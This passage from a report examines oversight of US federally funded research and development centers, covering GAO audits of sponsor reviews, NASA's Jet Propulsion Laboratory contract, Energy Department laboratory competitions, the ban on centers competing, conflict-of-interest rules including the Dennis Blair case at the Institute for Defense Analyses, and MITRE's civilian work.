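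Lincoln Laboratory's sponsor convened a panel of independent experts, who considered companies, universities and other laboratories as alternatives. The sponsor concluded that nobody else offered such a comprehensive set of capabilities. An earlier panel had reached much the same view before GAO's 2008 audit. Its members included a former assistant secretary of the Air Force, former senior officers and a former president of another center. They knew the field well, but most came from the laboratory's own professional community.

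In another justification, a sponsor argued that no other organization could match the expertise its contractor had gained over almost 70 years with the department. That may well be true, but the argument gets stronger with every renewal, whatever the quality of the work, so a sponsor that accepts it once will find it harder to reject five years later.

GAO set out only to describe these analyses. Its audit is good evidence that sponsors followed the procedure and wrote down their reasons, but GAO did not test whether the sponsors had made the right choice.

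### Measuring whether a center is any good

Sponsors have more trouble with the third item on the list, effectiveness. Sponsors of six of the ten centers told GAO that they struggled to measure it because research can take years to have an effect, and the effect may be hard to quantify. They used indirect measures instead, such as customer ratings and the rate at which a center transferred its technology to others.

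Customer ratings reveal some problems. One sponsor discusses corrective action with its center whenever a project scores three out of five or lower. Aerospace's sponsor collects ratings twice a year so that officials can fix a project while it is still running. However, each Aerospace customer fills in one form for all its projects, which could hide a bad one. High ratings are also weak evidence that the work was worth its price or that another organization would have done it less well. The Army planned to go further with its own study center, RAND's Arroyo Center, by checking after each project whether the research had produced a workable course of action and helped senior leaders make a decision.

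The Pentagon's research and engineering office approves the results of every review, but GAO found that the office had no guaranteed access to performance information between reviews. Sponsors had to report each center's staff time and funding every year, but not how well the center had performed. The office had also asked for spending by project, partly to find duplicated work, but some sponsors sent less detailed figures in the old format.

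GAO recommended that the department require sponsors to share performance information every year. The department agreed and nobody openly opposed this simple reporting requirement, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in mid-2026, at least three years later. In its latest update, from June 2025, GAO said the department was reviewing a revised instruction that it planned to issue that fiscal year, and that it also intended to release interim guidance. The existing instruction, the Department of Defense's *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018), had last changed in December 2019.

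The research office is the primary sponsor of Lincoln Laboratory, MITRE's defense center and the Software Engineering Institute, so it should already have their performance data. The problem here is that it both conducts their reviews and approves the results. These three centers received about 60% of the ten centers' defense funding in fiscal year 2021.

Gallo reports similar weaknesses at the Department of Homeland Security, citing a 2024 GAO audit. The office that manages the department's centers used incomplete survey responses without understanding the risks, and did not comprehensively analyze customers' written comments alongside their ratings. A separate check meant to prevent overlapping research may have missed some of the centers' projects.

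### The missing search at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

NASA's 2008 review of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory left out one of the five items, the consideration of alternative sources, because procurement staff had decided to put off the search until the contract and all its extensions were about to run out. NASA's Office of Inspector General (2009) audited that contract, worth about $1.5 billion a year, with the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), which runs the laboratory, in *NASA Should Reconsider the Award Evaluation Process and Contract Type*. The 2002 review had included a search for competitors, but the inspector general considered it "less than exhaustive".

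Good annual ratings could earn Caltech extra time on the contract, which would postpone the search for a rival. By the end of fiscal year 2008 it had earned 27 months, worth about $3.4 billion. The inspector general found that NASA's evaluators had given incomplete assessments or inappropriate ratings on 12 of 45 criteria for 2007. One evaluator found that the laboratory had missed the "satisfactory" standard because of its costs, but rated it "good" anyway to avoid penalizing its technical work. Cost control was supposed to make up at least 25% of the evaluation, but it made up between 5% and 14%.

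NASA agreed to look actively for alternatives. At about the same time, it asked for information from organizations that might run the laboratory, a step that people quoted by SpaceNews described as normal. Federal auditors had already faulted NASA 16 years earlier for ignoring the bidding process at the same laboratory, according to *Audit Criticizes NASA's Caltech Contract* (Los Angeles Times, 1993). Caltech still ran the laboratory in February 2026. It may be the best organization for the job, but NASA did not have the evidence to show that in 2009.

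### Do centers ever close?

GAO's two audits and Gallo's report do not describe any center that closed or lost its status because of a review, although none of them was designed to find such cases. GAO counted 38 centers in 2008, and there were 41 in early 2026, which suggests that closures have not outpaced openings. The large drop in the number of centers in the 1970s happened before the government required any reviews.

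All ten of the Defense Department's current centers date from 1984 or earlier, so each has survived every review since the requirement began. That doesn't prove the reviews are a formality, because any center that failed would no longer be among the ten.

The Homeland Security Institute is perhaps the closest thing to a case where a review changed something. The Department of Homeland Security founded this study center in 2004 and completed its first comprehensive review of a center in May 2008. It planned to open the next contract for studies and analysis to competition that year. Gallo's 2026 list does not include the institute and instead shows RAND running the department's operational analysis center. It is unclear how much the review contributed to this change. The department had not yet cleared the supporting documents for release when GAO finished its audit.

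A sponsor can also end its support for reasons that have little to do with performance, including political ones, so a change in the number of centers doesn't show which closures resulted from a review.

### What happened when Congress required competition

A sponsor can keep a laboratory open but let other organizations bid to run it, which is less drastic than closing it, especially if nobody else has its equipment. The Energy Department rarely did this until the 1990s. From fiscal year 1998 to 2009, Congress required it to open all its laboratory contracts to bidding unless the Secretary of Energy granted a waiver and sent the appropriations committees a detailed justification. Legislation singled out five laboratories, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, because their contracts dated back more than 50 years.

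By October 2008 the department had held contests for 13 of its 16 laboratory contracts. GAO reported the results:

| Winner | Contracts |
|---|---|
| The existing operator | 2 |
| A new consortium or company that included the existing operator | 8 |
| A different contractor | 3 |

The old operator therefore kept at least part of the work in 10 of 13 contests. Such partnerships can still change how a laboratory runs, since a new partner may bring its own managers, but they make it harder to remove an operator that has performed badly.

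The department first put the Los Alamos contract out to bid because of concerns about the operator's performance. It did so again for similar reasons a decade later, which suggests that the first competition had not solved the problem. In 2018 the University of California returned as a partner of the research nonprofit Battelle and the Texas A&M University System. Gallo notes that press reports questioned whether the new team could improve much given the university's return.

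In 2009 the Energy Department acknowledged some efficiencies and better contract terms, but said that in most cases the new contractors had not outperformed the old ones overall. It also thought the improvements might have come without competition.

This evidence is useful, but there are reasons to discount it. Congress had imposed the contests on the department, whose staff spent about 18 months on each one, so officials had grounds to dislike them. The old operator was also part of most of the winning teams, so similar performance is unsurprising. And comparing operators before and after a contest misses any improvements the old operator may have made earlier because it expected to face rivals.

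### Is competition worth the trouble?

Supporters of competition argue that supervision alone is not enough. An Energy Department commission concluded in 2003 that competition "imposes discipline" and can produce better work and more efficient management than oversight can. The Defense Department's experience gives this some support, because its officials find effectiveness hard to measure and have to guess what other organizations could do. Bids would at least show them who wanted the work, on what terms and at what cost.

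Opponents say that contests are expensive and disrupt research. At a large laboratory the disruption is probably the stronger objection, because staff may spend well over a year not knowing who will employ them, and long-term stability was one of the original reasons for having centers. In 2009 the Energy Department estimated that a bidder would spend $3 million to $5 million preparing its proposal, which is about a thousandth of the $3.9 billion that Los Alamos spent on federal research in 2024. For the smallest center the same sum would be close to a year's spending, though a bid to run it would presumably cost less.

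A contest may also attract no rivals. The Department of Health and Human Services opened the contract for its cancer laboratory to competition in 2001 and received one offer, from the company that then held the contract until its renewal in 2008. Before that renewal, the department publicly invited others to submit statements of their capabilities. A few showed interest at first, but none submitted one. Other firms may have been able to do the job but expected to lose, and few will spend millions of dollars on a bid they don't expect to win.

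Since December 2009 the Energy Department has decided case by case whether to hold a competition for a laboratory's operating contract, with a stated preference for doing so. It generally holds one when an operator performs poorly, when it sees a chance of lower costs or better technical work, when viable alternatives exist, or when it wants to change a laboratory's mission. This seems more sensible than competing every contract or none, because a competition is most likely to be worth its cost when the sponsor has a reason to want a change. But it only works if the sponsor can recognize poor performance, and the reviews are weakest at identifying it.

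In 2016 the Defense Business Board recommended that independent experts review each defense center's mission, the quality of its work and whether the Defense Department still needs its expertise every seven to ten years. Such a review would probably cost far less than a contest and rely less on the opinions of satisfied customers, though the department would still decide whether to act on the findings.

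## What does the ban on competing forbid?

The competition ban applies all the time, unlike the reviews, which come only every five years. A center may not bid against companies for federal work, but an agency may still give the center the same work directly, without inviting bids. Centers and industry argue mostly about these direct assignments.

### The wording of the ban

The older version of the ban, in *Sponsoring agreements*, stops a center from "competing with any non-FFRDC concern in response to a Federal agency request for ...". The only exception is a contract to operate an FFRDC.

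The ban applies only to competition with organizations that are not centers, so two centers could bid against each other without breaking it. *FAR Overhaul* extended the ban from requests for proposals to federal contracts in general, but grants still seem to fall outside it, because the same part of the regulation distinguishes grants from contracts.

The exception matters most to an operator such as the Aerospace Corporation, which is nearly the same organization as its center. Without the exception, such an operator might not be able to bid to keep its contract if the sponsor opened it to competition.

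The Defense Department's rules are stricter in some ways and looser in others. Instruction 5000.77 bars the department's centers from bidding against "any organization", including other centers. But a 1994 law made an exception for three laboratories: Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, and the Center for Communications and Computing, which the Institute for Defense Analyses runs for the National Security Agency. The department's *Class Deviation* keeps this exception, which lets the three respond to solicitations for programs that promote research, development, demonstration or technology transfer. That covers much of a laboratory's work, so Lincoln Laboratory can compete with universities and companies for a research program, while Aerospace and MITRE's defense center cannot.

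This brings the three laboratories closer to university affiliated research centers. The Department of Defense's (2010) management plan for those centers generally let them compete for science and technology work, but usually barred them from competing with industry for development or production contracts that draw on engineering expertise they had built up under sole-source awards. That rule more precisely targets the unfairness companies complain about, which is having to bid against a rival whose skills the government paid for.

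### The center's parent

The ban does not cover a center's parent organization or the parent's other units. This is the only workable arrangement for universities, since few would agree to run a laboratory if doing so barred all their departments from bidding for federal research. But a nonprofit whose main business is running centers could use the same freedom to defeat the purpose of the ban, by setting up a sister unit and bidding through that.

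The Department of Defense closes this loophole through its sponsoring agreements. The parent's outside work must not duplicate or compete with the center's core work, and the parent must not win outside work with information it has only because it runs the center. A nonprofit parent may work for public bodies and other nonprofits, but normally not for companies. If the sponsor makes an exception, the work must benefit the center's mission and the parent cannot do it on an exclusive basis. These limits can affect the parent's whole business, and MITRE eventually spun off some of its outside work as a separate organization.

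Universities get more freedom. They may work for companies, and the department does not require them to disclose what they do outside the center, because it wants to protect academic freedom. It reserves the right to terminate the center if the university's other activities conflict with the center's public purpose. But the department would be unlikely to give up Lincoln Laboratory over one awkward contract elsewhere at MIT, so it probably relies on the university's own judgment for anything short of a serious conflict.

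### An invented case: repair software

Suppose an Air Force office wants software to schedule repairs across a large fleet of aircraft. Nobody knows whether the idea will work, so the office asks Lincoln Laboratory to build a prototype, which is normal work for a laboratory. The office must explain why a center should do the work rather than another source, and the laboratory's primary sponsor must agree that it fits the laboratory's core competencies. The competition ban does not apply because the office has not invited bids.

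The prototype works, and the office decides to buy a finished system from industry. A center can also draft the technical requirements, assess the companies' bids and test what the winner delivers, but officials must choose the winner themselves. The office would probably do better to ask MITRE's defense center than Lincoln Laboratory, whose engineers would be judging alternatives to their own design.

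When the office requests proposals, the ban generally prevents both centers from submitting one. Lincoln Laboratory could submit its own proposal only if the purchase counted as the kind of research or technology program that the 1994 law covers, and a finished scheduling system for everyday use probably would not. Either center could have answered an earlier request for information about its capabilities, unless its sponsor had forbidden it. The regulation does not mention joining a company's bid as a subcontractor, but a center that did so would be helping one bidder beat the others, which is hard to reconcile with the ban.

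The hardest case is when the office asks a center to write the finished software without ever going to industry. The center is not bidding against anyone, so it does not break the competition ban. The task should still fail a different test if several companies already sell suitable software, because the office will struggle to explain why it needs a center. But the instruction requires only a justification and does not require the office to ask companies what they could offer. An office that has not asked may sincerely believe that nobody else can do the job.

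The ban on manufacturing also protects companies less in software than in hardware. A laboratory that has designed a radar would need a factory to make a hundred of them, and the regulation bars it from producing them in quantity unless legislation allows it. The Air Force could copy a software prototype to every base at almost no cost, and the regulation does not define "quantity production" for software. The department prohibits using center staff in place of support contractors, so user support and routine updates should go to a company, but the sponsor still has to decide when a prototype has become a product.

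### Commercial sales, licenses and new companies

The ban on bidding applies only when the federal government is the buyer, but a center must not use its privileged access to compete with the private sector, whoever the customer is. The Defense Department also prohibits its centers from doing commercial work. MITRE says that "by law" centers cannot manufacture products or compete directly with industry. This is a fair summary for most defense centers, but it leaves out the exceptions for laboratories and for manufacturing that legislation authorizes.

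A center's inventions can still reach the market, but usually through a company, because the center cannot mass-produce them itself. Gallo notes that the Defense Department's definition of a research and development laboratory includes transferring technology to the private sector. Licensing is a common way to do this. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 generally lets universities and nonprofits keep the rights to inventions they make with federal money, while the government gets a license to use them. MIT can therefore license a Lincoln Laboratory invention to a company, which then pays to turn it into a product.

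Licensing can create the kind of commercial tie that the ban is meant to prevent. A laboratory that has spent years helping one company develop a product may want that company to succeed, and an agency may later ask the laboratory whether to buy the product. A center therefore needs its primary sponsor's advance approval to take part in planning technology transfer with industry. Under the Department of Defense criteria, the center and its staff must stay free of conflicts of interest, and the activity must fit the center's mission without harming its core work.

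Employees who leave a center also take technology with them. In 1957 the engineers Ken Olsen and Harlan Anderson left Lincoln Laboratory to found Digital Equipment Corporation, which became one of the world's largest computer makers. MITRE began a year later as a nonprofit to put the laboratory's air defense technology into practice. The competition ban did not exist then, but it would not have stopped either organization, because it binds the center rather than its former employees. A company that they start can bid for federal contracts like any other. Patents, confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules determine what they can take with them.

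### Is a direct task unfair competition?

Contractors argue that tasks an agency gives directly to a center are a form of competition that only the center can win. Companies don't get to make an offer, as they would in an open contest.

The Professional Services Council made this case in 2012, mainly about systems engineering, and repeated it in a letter to two senior senators on the defense appropriations subcommittee (Professional Services Council, 2019). The council accepted that centers have legitimate functions, including basic research that is not profitable enough for companies to invest in and some work as a "trusted agent". But it argued that the Defense Department too often gave centers work that companies could do at least as well and for less money. The council said the 2009 law should have moved work toward companies, but that centers kept taking on technical work companies should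 have been doing.

The letter asserts that center staff cost much more than companies' staff, but gives no figures. It also gives no example of a task that was given to the wrong organization. Both omissions are serious because the letter comes from an interested party.

The Defense Science Board (1997), which advises the Defense Department, had reached a similar view with less obvious self-interest, though its task force heard from McKinsey and Perot Systems, which sold consulting and systems integration. The task force agreed that the centers did high-quality work, but thought that much of it no longer required a center. When the Air Force needed the Aerospace Corporation in 1960, there was no commercial space industry, but by the 1990s there was a strong one. Operations research had spread so widely that car rental companies used it. The task force also feared that centers were falling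 behind the private sector in software and communications because, without competition, they had too little reason to keep up. If so, the department would be getting worse advice as well as paying too much for it.

The task force proposed limiting each center's mission to specific projects for which no alternative source existed and opening everything else to bids. If the remaining work was too little to sustain a center, the department would close it and put all its work out to bid. These proposals applied mainly to the study centers and the systems engineering centers. The task force postponed its final recommendations on the three laboratories.

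The task force relied on general knowledge of what commercial firms could do rather than on actual bids for the centers' tasks. It pointed out that sponsors lacked good information about other suppliers' costs and capabilities because they never held competitions. That is a good reason to hold some, but it also means the task force could not have known how many would find a better or cheaper supplier.

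Senior officials who used the centers had "unusually strong adverse reactions" to the report, according to the board's chairman, Craig Fields, who attached a summary of their comments and encouraged readers to consider both sides. These officials knew the work well, so their reaction deserves some weight, but they also benefited from being able to avoid a competition. The task force cited a 1994 audit by the department's inspector general, which found that sponsors justified using centers partly by how quickly and easily they could assign work to them.

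### The case for neutrality

Defenders of the centers mainly argue that a firm with products to sell cannot be neutral, however good its engineers are. MITRE argues that government and industry can trust centers with sensitive information because the centers will not use it to gain a competitive advantage. In an earlier management plan, the Department of Defense wrote that freedom from conflicts let centers help it in ways that companies and nonprofits working for industry could not. The Defense Business Board accepted much of this argument in 2016 and added that centers sometimes have deep historical knowledge that companies lack.

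This argument is convincing for some tasks and weak for others. A nondisclosure agreement would only partly protect a missile manufacturer that had to show its designs to an adviser that also builds missiles, because the adviser's engineers could not forget the designs when they worked on their own company's next bid. But writing the repair software in the example does not require seeing a competitor's secrets, so an agency that has a center write it gains little from the center's neutrality and is mostly paying for convenience.

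Engineering firms that do not make products fall somewhere in between. Such a firm could be neutral among missile manufacturers as long as none of them owned it or paid it for other work. But it would still have to win its next contract, perhaps against other engineering firms whose methods and prices it had seen while advising the government. An agency could write restrictions on this into the firm's contract, but the more it restricted the firm's other business, the more steady work it would probably have to offer in return, which would make the firm much like a center.

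Special access can also be an argument against giving centers work without competition. A center that advises an agency learns early what the agency needs, and may then be the obvious choice for the work. Gallo reports that in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016, Congress required the Defense Department to review whether its technical advisers, including centers, gained unfair competitive advantages, and to issue new guidance if necessary. An accompanying statement directed the department to examine how well its nondisclosure agreements and conflict-of-interest policies worked, and how it chose between direct awards and open competition. So Congress did not assume that nonprofit status or a ban on bidding had solved the problem.

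### Mission creep

How much work a center can receive without competition depends on how its sponsor defines its mission, and missions tend to widen. This "mission creep" takes a center beyond its original purpose, into new fields or to new customers. Suppose the Army sees Lincoln Laboratory's repair software and asks for a version for its trucks, and then the Coast Guard wants one for its ships. Each request might look like a sensible use of the laboratory's existing skills. After a few years, though, the laboratory would be a regular supplier of maintenance software without ever having bid against a company.

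The competition ban cannot prevent this, so a clear mission statement has to. The Defense Science Board found that the centers' statements were too general to do so. They included areas such as "resource management" and "technology assessment and application", which were common to several centers and many private organizations.

Some expansion is reasonable. Lincoln Laboratory completed its original air defense project long ago, and few people would argue that it should have closed then. The yearly appropriations act also bars new defense centers, so when a new need arises, the Defense Department has to use an existing center or go elsewhere. Gallo quotes a 1995 Energy Department task force that wanted the department to manage carefully any use of its laboratories' skills on new problems. The task force said that this should not be "a license to expand" into areas that other researchers already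 handled well.

If outside work at one of the Energy Department's Office of Science laboratories exceeds 20% of the laboratory's operating budget, the department must review the work in depth before approving it. (Gallo writes "20% above" the operating budget, but that would let outside work exceed the entire budget before a review, so the threshold is presumably 20% of the budget.) Gallo cites the 1995 task force for this rule, so the department may have changed the figure since. The rule as described does not cover the three nuclear weapons laboratories, which belong to a different part of the department.

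Reaching the threshold triggers a review, after which the department can still approve the work. The review is meant to keep outside customers from interfering with the department's own research, so it protects the sponsor more than industry. A laboratory could avoid review while spending 15% of its budget on outside work that companies would gladly do, whereas one that spent 30% on work nobody else can do would be reviewed. Below the threshold, companies are protected mainly by the paperwork on private alternatives, and the agency that wants the work prepares it.

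## How do the conflict-of-interest rules reach an operator and its affiliates?

The competition ban applies only to the center, but a conflict of interest can start anywhere in the organization that runs it. A sister company's customers, a trustee's shares or a researcher's spouse could give a center a reason to bias its advice. The conflict-of-interest rules therefore also cover the operator's other business and its employees' finances.

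### Three kinds of conflict

Procurement rules distinguish three kinds of organizational conflict of interest: biased ground rules, impaired objectivity and unequal access to information. The Defense Department, NASA and the General Services Administration defined all three in a rule they proposed in January 2025, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (Federal Register, 2025).

Biased ground rules arise when a contractor's work for the government shapes the terms of a later purchase. For example, MITRE's defense center might write the specifications for a new command system. If a MITRE affiliate sold software for such systems, the center's engineers might ask for features that the affiliate's product already had. They might do this unintentionally, since people tend to specify what they know.

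Impaired objectivity means that an organization has a financial or other reason to give biased advice. The Aerospace Corporation would have this problem if it had to decide whether a rocket was ready to launch while earning money from the rocket's manufacturer. The conflict can exist even when no one is bidding for a contract, because the harm is that the Air Force may get bad advice.

Unequal access to information means that the government has shown one bidder something the others have not seen, which gives that bidder an unfair advantage. For example, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory might study several manufacturers' confidential radar designs for the Air Force. If those designs reached an MIT affiliate that was bidding for a radar contract, the other bidders would have good reason to complain.

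The competition ban normally prevents a center from bidding, which removes much of the danger from biased ground rules and unequal access within the center itself. The ban does little about impaired objectivity, and it does not cover affiliates.

The 2025 proposal also does not treat the "natural advantage" a company gains in a competition from earlier government work as a conflict in itself, though contractors often complain about it. A center's decades of experience with one agency would therefore not count as a conflict, however hard that experience made it for anyone else to get the work.

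### What the regulation demands

For most contractors, a conflict of interest is a problem to manage. Subpart 9.5 of the FAR requires the contracting officer, who signs contracts for the agency, to look for conflicts and resolve them before awarding a contract. The officer can define the task to leave little room for subjective judgment, take advice from more than one contractor, or bar the contractor from related work for a reasonable period. The agency can also waive the rules. According to the law firm Steptoe's commentary, *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*, these provisions have hardly changed since the 1960s, so much of the guidance comes from decisions on bid protests, in which companies challenge an agency's handling of a contract.

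The regulation is stricter with centers. They must be free of such conflicts altogether, and the rule for them mentions no waiver. A sponsoring agreement can be stricter still. In 2006, the Defense Department's agreement with the Institute for Defense Analyses called for freedom from perceived conflicts as well as actual ones.

But centers probably face less outside scrutiny than ordinary contractors. A company that loses a competition has a strong incentive to find out whether the winner had a conflict. A center's sole-source contract has no losing bidder, so its sponsor must find conflicts itself or rely on the operator to report them.

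### How operators comply

The first safeguard is the required separation between a center and its parent, which allows a firewall, a set of procedures that keep information in one part of an organization from reaching another. A firewall can work well against unequal access to information. It is much less useful against impaired objectivity, because the center's staff may still know which companies pay their parent, and a president who runs both organizations cannot be made to forget one's interests when making decisions for the other.

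Nondisclosure agreements extend the protection to individuals. According to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45*, the rewritten part 3 of the FAR requires contractors to obtain a signed agreement from each covered employee and to prohibit the use of non-public information for personal gain. These agreements can deter leaks, but an employee who signs one can still own shares in a company whose product the center is assessing.

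The Defense Department therefore requires disclosure too. Under Instruction 5000.77, an operator must screen people for conflicts and have them disclose financial and other interests that might affect their objectivity. The operator must report any conflict to the contracting officer and the primary sponsor as soon as it identifies one. The rules cover researchers, executives, directors, trustees, consultants and subcontractors' employees if they can materially influence a finding that affects their outside interests. These rules and the department's limits on a nonprofit parent's outside work let a sponsor ask about much of what an operator does, unless the operator is a university.

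### The president who sat on a supplier's board

In 2006 the conflict-of-interest system failed at the top of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs three centers. Its president, Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific, was also a director of two companies that supplied parts for the F-22 fighter. EDO, a defense company, made missile launchers for the plane, and Tyco made small electronic components for it.

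The institute completed two studies of the F-22 while he was president. The first, in August 2005, was an independent estimate of the aircraft's cost. The second, in May 2006, compared buying 60 aircraft under a single three-year contract with buying them a year at a time, and found that the three-year contract would save about $225 million. The law allowed a multiyear contract only if it would produce "substantial savings", and the Air Force relied entirely on the institute's study to show that it would. The Air Force would normally have made the comparison itself, but time was short and the institute already knew the program from the first study.

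POGO's *Preying On The Taxpayer*, a report by a watchdog group, revealed that Blair owned 1,787 EDO shares and 30,000 stock options in July 2006. By then the Senate had voted on the contract, after lobbyists for Lockheed, the F-22's manufacturer, promoted the institute's findings. Senator John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, called the situation "extremely, extremely disturbing" at a hearing that month, according to Government Executive's *Senator concerned contracting report may have been tainted* (2006). He and two colleagues asked the Pentagon for an independent review.

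The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Alleged Conflict of Interest* (2006) concluded that Blair had violated the institute's conflict-of-interest standards but had not affected either study. The office based its authority to investigate on the sponsoring agreement and the task orders for the studies, so the agreement gave the government a way to examine the conduct of a private nonprofit's president.

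The institute had one conflict-of-interest policy for employees and another for trustees, and both applied to Blair, although he had told the Washington Post that there was none for officers. Employees had to stay out of any work related to a company in which they had a significant interest, and regular employees generally could not be directors of such companies. Before Blair became president, he and the trustees' search committee had agreed that he would withdraw from studies that concerned EDO.

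He nevertheless joined the senior review group for the cost estimate and signed the task orders for both studies. He told investigators that he had considered the conflict and decided he did not need to withdraw, without consulting anyone at the institute. He reasoned that the study would not examine EDO separately, that the company's stake was small, and that the institute's president should make sure an important study was good. He was right that the stake was small, since EDO's launchers accounted for less than half of 1% of the F-22's cost. But the institute's rules did not leave the decision to his own judgment. He clearly knew how to withdraw, because in December 2005 he had stayed out of a study of bomb-jamming equipment that EDO and a Tyco subsidiary both made.

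Blair had listed both directorships on his disclosure form every year from 2003 to 2006. The institute's general counsel summarized the trustees' forms for the chairman of the board and for Blair, who was the president, so Blair was one of the two people best placed to notice his own conflict. The investigators concluded that the institute's oversight had been too weak to catch his failure to withdraw.

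Their conclusion that he had no influence is plausible, but it rests mostly on testimony. They interviewed Blair and ten other people, including six analysts who had worked on both studies. All six analysts said that he had no part in the savings study and that the published savings matched their working papers, and none remembered him contributing anything of substance to the cost estimate. But the analysts were Blair's employees and had a stake in the institute's reputation. Blair himself had told the Post that he had been heavily involved in the savings study, though he later said he had confused it with the cost estimate. The Pentagon decided to pursue the multiyear contract in December 2005, a month before it ordered the savings study, so even a biased study could not have prompted that decision.

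Blair left EDO's board at the end of July 2006, then gave his shares to charity and forfeited his options. He resigned from the institute in September. The inspector general made no recommendations. Barack Obama still chose him to lead national intelligence in January 2009, when The Washington Times (2009) revisited the violation.

### What GAO found in 2019

Thirteen years after the Blair inquiry, GAO examined conflict-of-interest policies at the Defense Department's five study and analysis centers as part of a broader review. The centers were the Institute for Defense Analyses' study center, the Center for Naval Analyses and three that RAND runs under a single corporate policy. The auditors read the policies and interviewed officials and the centers' representatives, partly about conflicts that arose between fiscal years 2013 and 2017.

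All five centers had policies and practices that included key elements of the department's instruction. The Institute for Defense Analyses had automated its screening and checked employees for ties to relevant companies at the start of each project. This improves on a system that collected Blair's disclosures but did not act on them. The institute could waive a financial interest worth less than $15,000 in a single company. RAND also screened people project by project, because its staff did not know in advance what they would be working on. The Center for Naval Analyses required ethics training. Employees who had not finished it could not use the timecard system, so they could not get paid.

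The centers described several potential conflicts they had resolved. One RAND employee inherited shares during a project and sold them. Another left a project that overlapped with a spouse's commercial work. The Center for Naval Analyses assigned a different project to an employee whose spouse worked for the Navy.

These solutions are sensible, but all three cases are relatively easy. An employee can sell shares or change projects, but an operator cannot easily give up a large customer or a whole line of business. GAO also described the centers' systems but did not report testing whether they caught every conflict, for example by comparing employees' investments with their assignments. Gallo writes that the review found the policies and practices in line with the regulation and the department's guidance, which is slightly stronger than GAO's own wording.

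The representatives said they tried to deal with potential conflicts before they became reportable. Sponsors should want this, but it makes the number of reports hard to interpret. If a sponsor receives none, its center may be very careful or may be failing to notice conflicts.

### Affiliates and other customers

An operator can keep work for other customers outside the competition ban by putting it into a separate company. But the 2025 definitions of conflict of interest cover an organization "or its affiliate", so using a separate company would not remove a conflict.

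MITRE Engenuity, a nonprofit foundation that MITRE launched in 2019 to work with industry, shows the difficulty. Suppose a cybersecurity company paid the foundation for a project, and a federal agency then asked one of MITRE's centers whether to buy the company's product. If the center advised against it, the foundation could lose a customer. A firewall could keep the foundation's files from the center's engineers, but they might well know who its customers were. It would be safer for the center to decline the task, or for the agency to get a second opinion. Occasional conflicts of this kind would be manageable, but an operator that mainly sold products, such as a commercial AI developer, could face them constantly.

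A center can also have a conflict without any affiliate, if its advice leads to more work for itself. An adviser that tells the Air Force it needs a new prototype, and then receives the order to build one, gains from its own recommendation even though it competed against nobody. Congress responded to this risk in section 895 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016, which ordered the Defense Department to review its technical advisers. The section covered sole-source task orders to companies, university affiliated research centers and the government's own laboratories, as well as FFRDCs.

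Section 895 was a mild response, because the department could comply without changing its rules if it saw no need for a change. GAO's 2019 review does not show whether the problem went away, because it covered study centers, while section 895 was mainly about advisers that provide systems engineering and technical direction.

The following year's authorization act ordered a three-year pilot program to streamline the centers' access to the department's sensitive data. GAO examined how the department was protecting the data and evaluating the pilot, and made six recommendations. Faster access saves time on legitimate research, but it also gives a center more information that it must keep from its affiliates. David Berteau, president of the Professional Services Council, an industry group, told Federal News Network that adding staff at the centers, as a House spending bill for 2020 proposed,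 could further blur the lines on conflicts of interest.

### An unfinished rule

The January 2025 proposal was meant to carry out the December 2022 Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act. It drew partly on an earlier attempt, as Prince, Ramish and colleagues (2025) explain in *Preventing the Fox From Guarding the Henhouse*. That attempt began in 2011, and the agencies withdrew it in 2021.

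The new proposal has also moved slowly. A regulatory agenda in the Federal Register (2025) still listed it that September. The proposal would have put the conflict rules in part 3, but the overhaul of that part went ahead without it. The FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, said it would handle the subject separately. The council formally proposed the new part 3 in June 2026, with mainly stylistic changes, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). In September 2026, it proposed a new version of part 9, which now contains the conflict rules. The September proposals were the second of three sets, and Wiley expected the last in 2026, according to its tracking page, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026).

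If the agencies adopt the 2025 proposal as written, standard contract clauses will require bidders to disclose conflicts, and bidders' plans for reducing those conflicts will become part of the contract. Contractors will also have to report conflicts that emerge later. But contracting officers will gain the power to accept a risk of impaired objectivity if they consider it manageable and think the benefit of using that contractor outweighs the risk. Under existing case law, an officer must determine that the conflict has been adequately mitigated.

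The proposal would not amend part 35, so centers would still have to be completely free of organizational conflicts. A contracting officer could then use the general rule to accept a risk that the rule for centers appears to forbid, and the proposal's summary does not explain which rule should prevail.

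## What happened when MITRE took on other customers?

In January 1996 MITRE transferred all its civilian work outside aviation to a new nonprofit company, Mitretek Systems, after the Defense Department refused to let it run that work through an affiliate. Two years later MITRE was operating a new center for the Treasury.

### Civilian work before the split

MITRE had civilian customers almost from the beginning. It started work on air traffic control for the Federal Aviation Administration in 1959, a year after its founding, according to MITRE's *Our Story*, and in 1990 that work became a center in its own right. Other agencies had similar problems, and engineers who could connect radars to a command post could often do much the same for police or hospital records. By the late 1980s MITRE was helping to design a computer system for the Securities and Exchange Commission and to upgrade medical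 information systems at the National Institutes of Health, according to Halasz's company history, *MITRE Corporation*. It also designed a national crime information system for the FBI.

In the early 1970s, the Defense Department urged its centers to find other customers. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) describes a 1976 departmental study of the results. The study found that centers that had not diversified shrank along with the defense research budget, and their efficiency and morale suffered. It nevertheless advised the systems engineering centers to stick to defense work and adjust their staffs to the budget. It also recommended that MITRE create a separate organization for its other work, which is roughly what MITRE did 20 years later.

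The work that caused the trouble was a small part of MITRE's business. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996), an April report with the same main title, breaks down MITRE's $590 million of funding in fiscal year 1994. The defense center received $437 million and the aviation center $90 million. The other $63 million, or 11%, went to two units outside the centers, one for information systems and one for environment, resources and space.

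Commercial engineering firms objected anyway. They said they could do the work for less, and complained that MITRE paid no taxes and did not have to bid. They also resented MITRE's power over them, since it helped the military review their proposals and monitor their performance. This last complaint seems the most serious, because a company might have hesitated to compete with MITRE for an FBI project if MITRE's engineers would be assessing the company's next Air Force bid.

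### Why MITRE split

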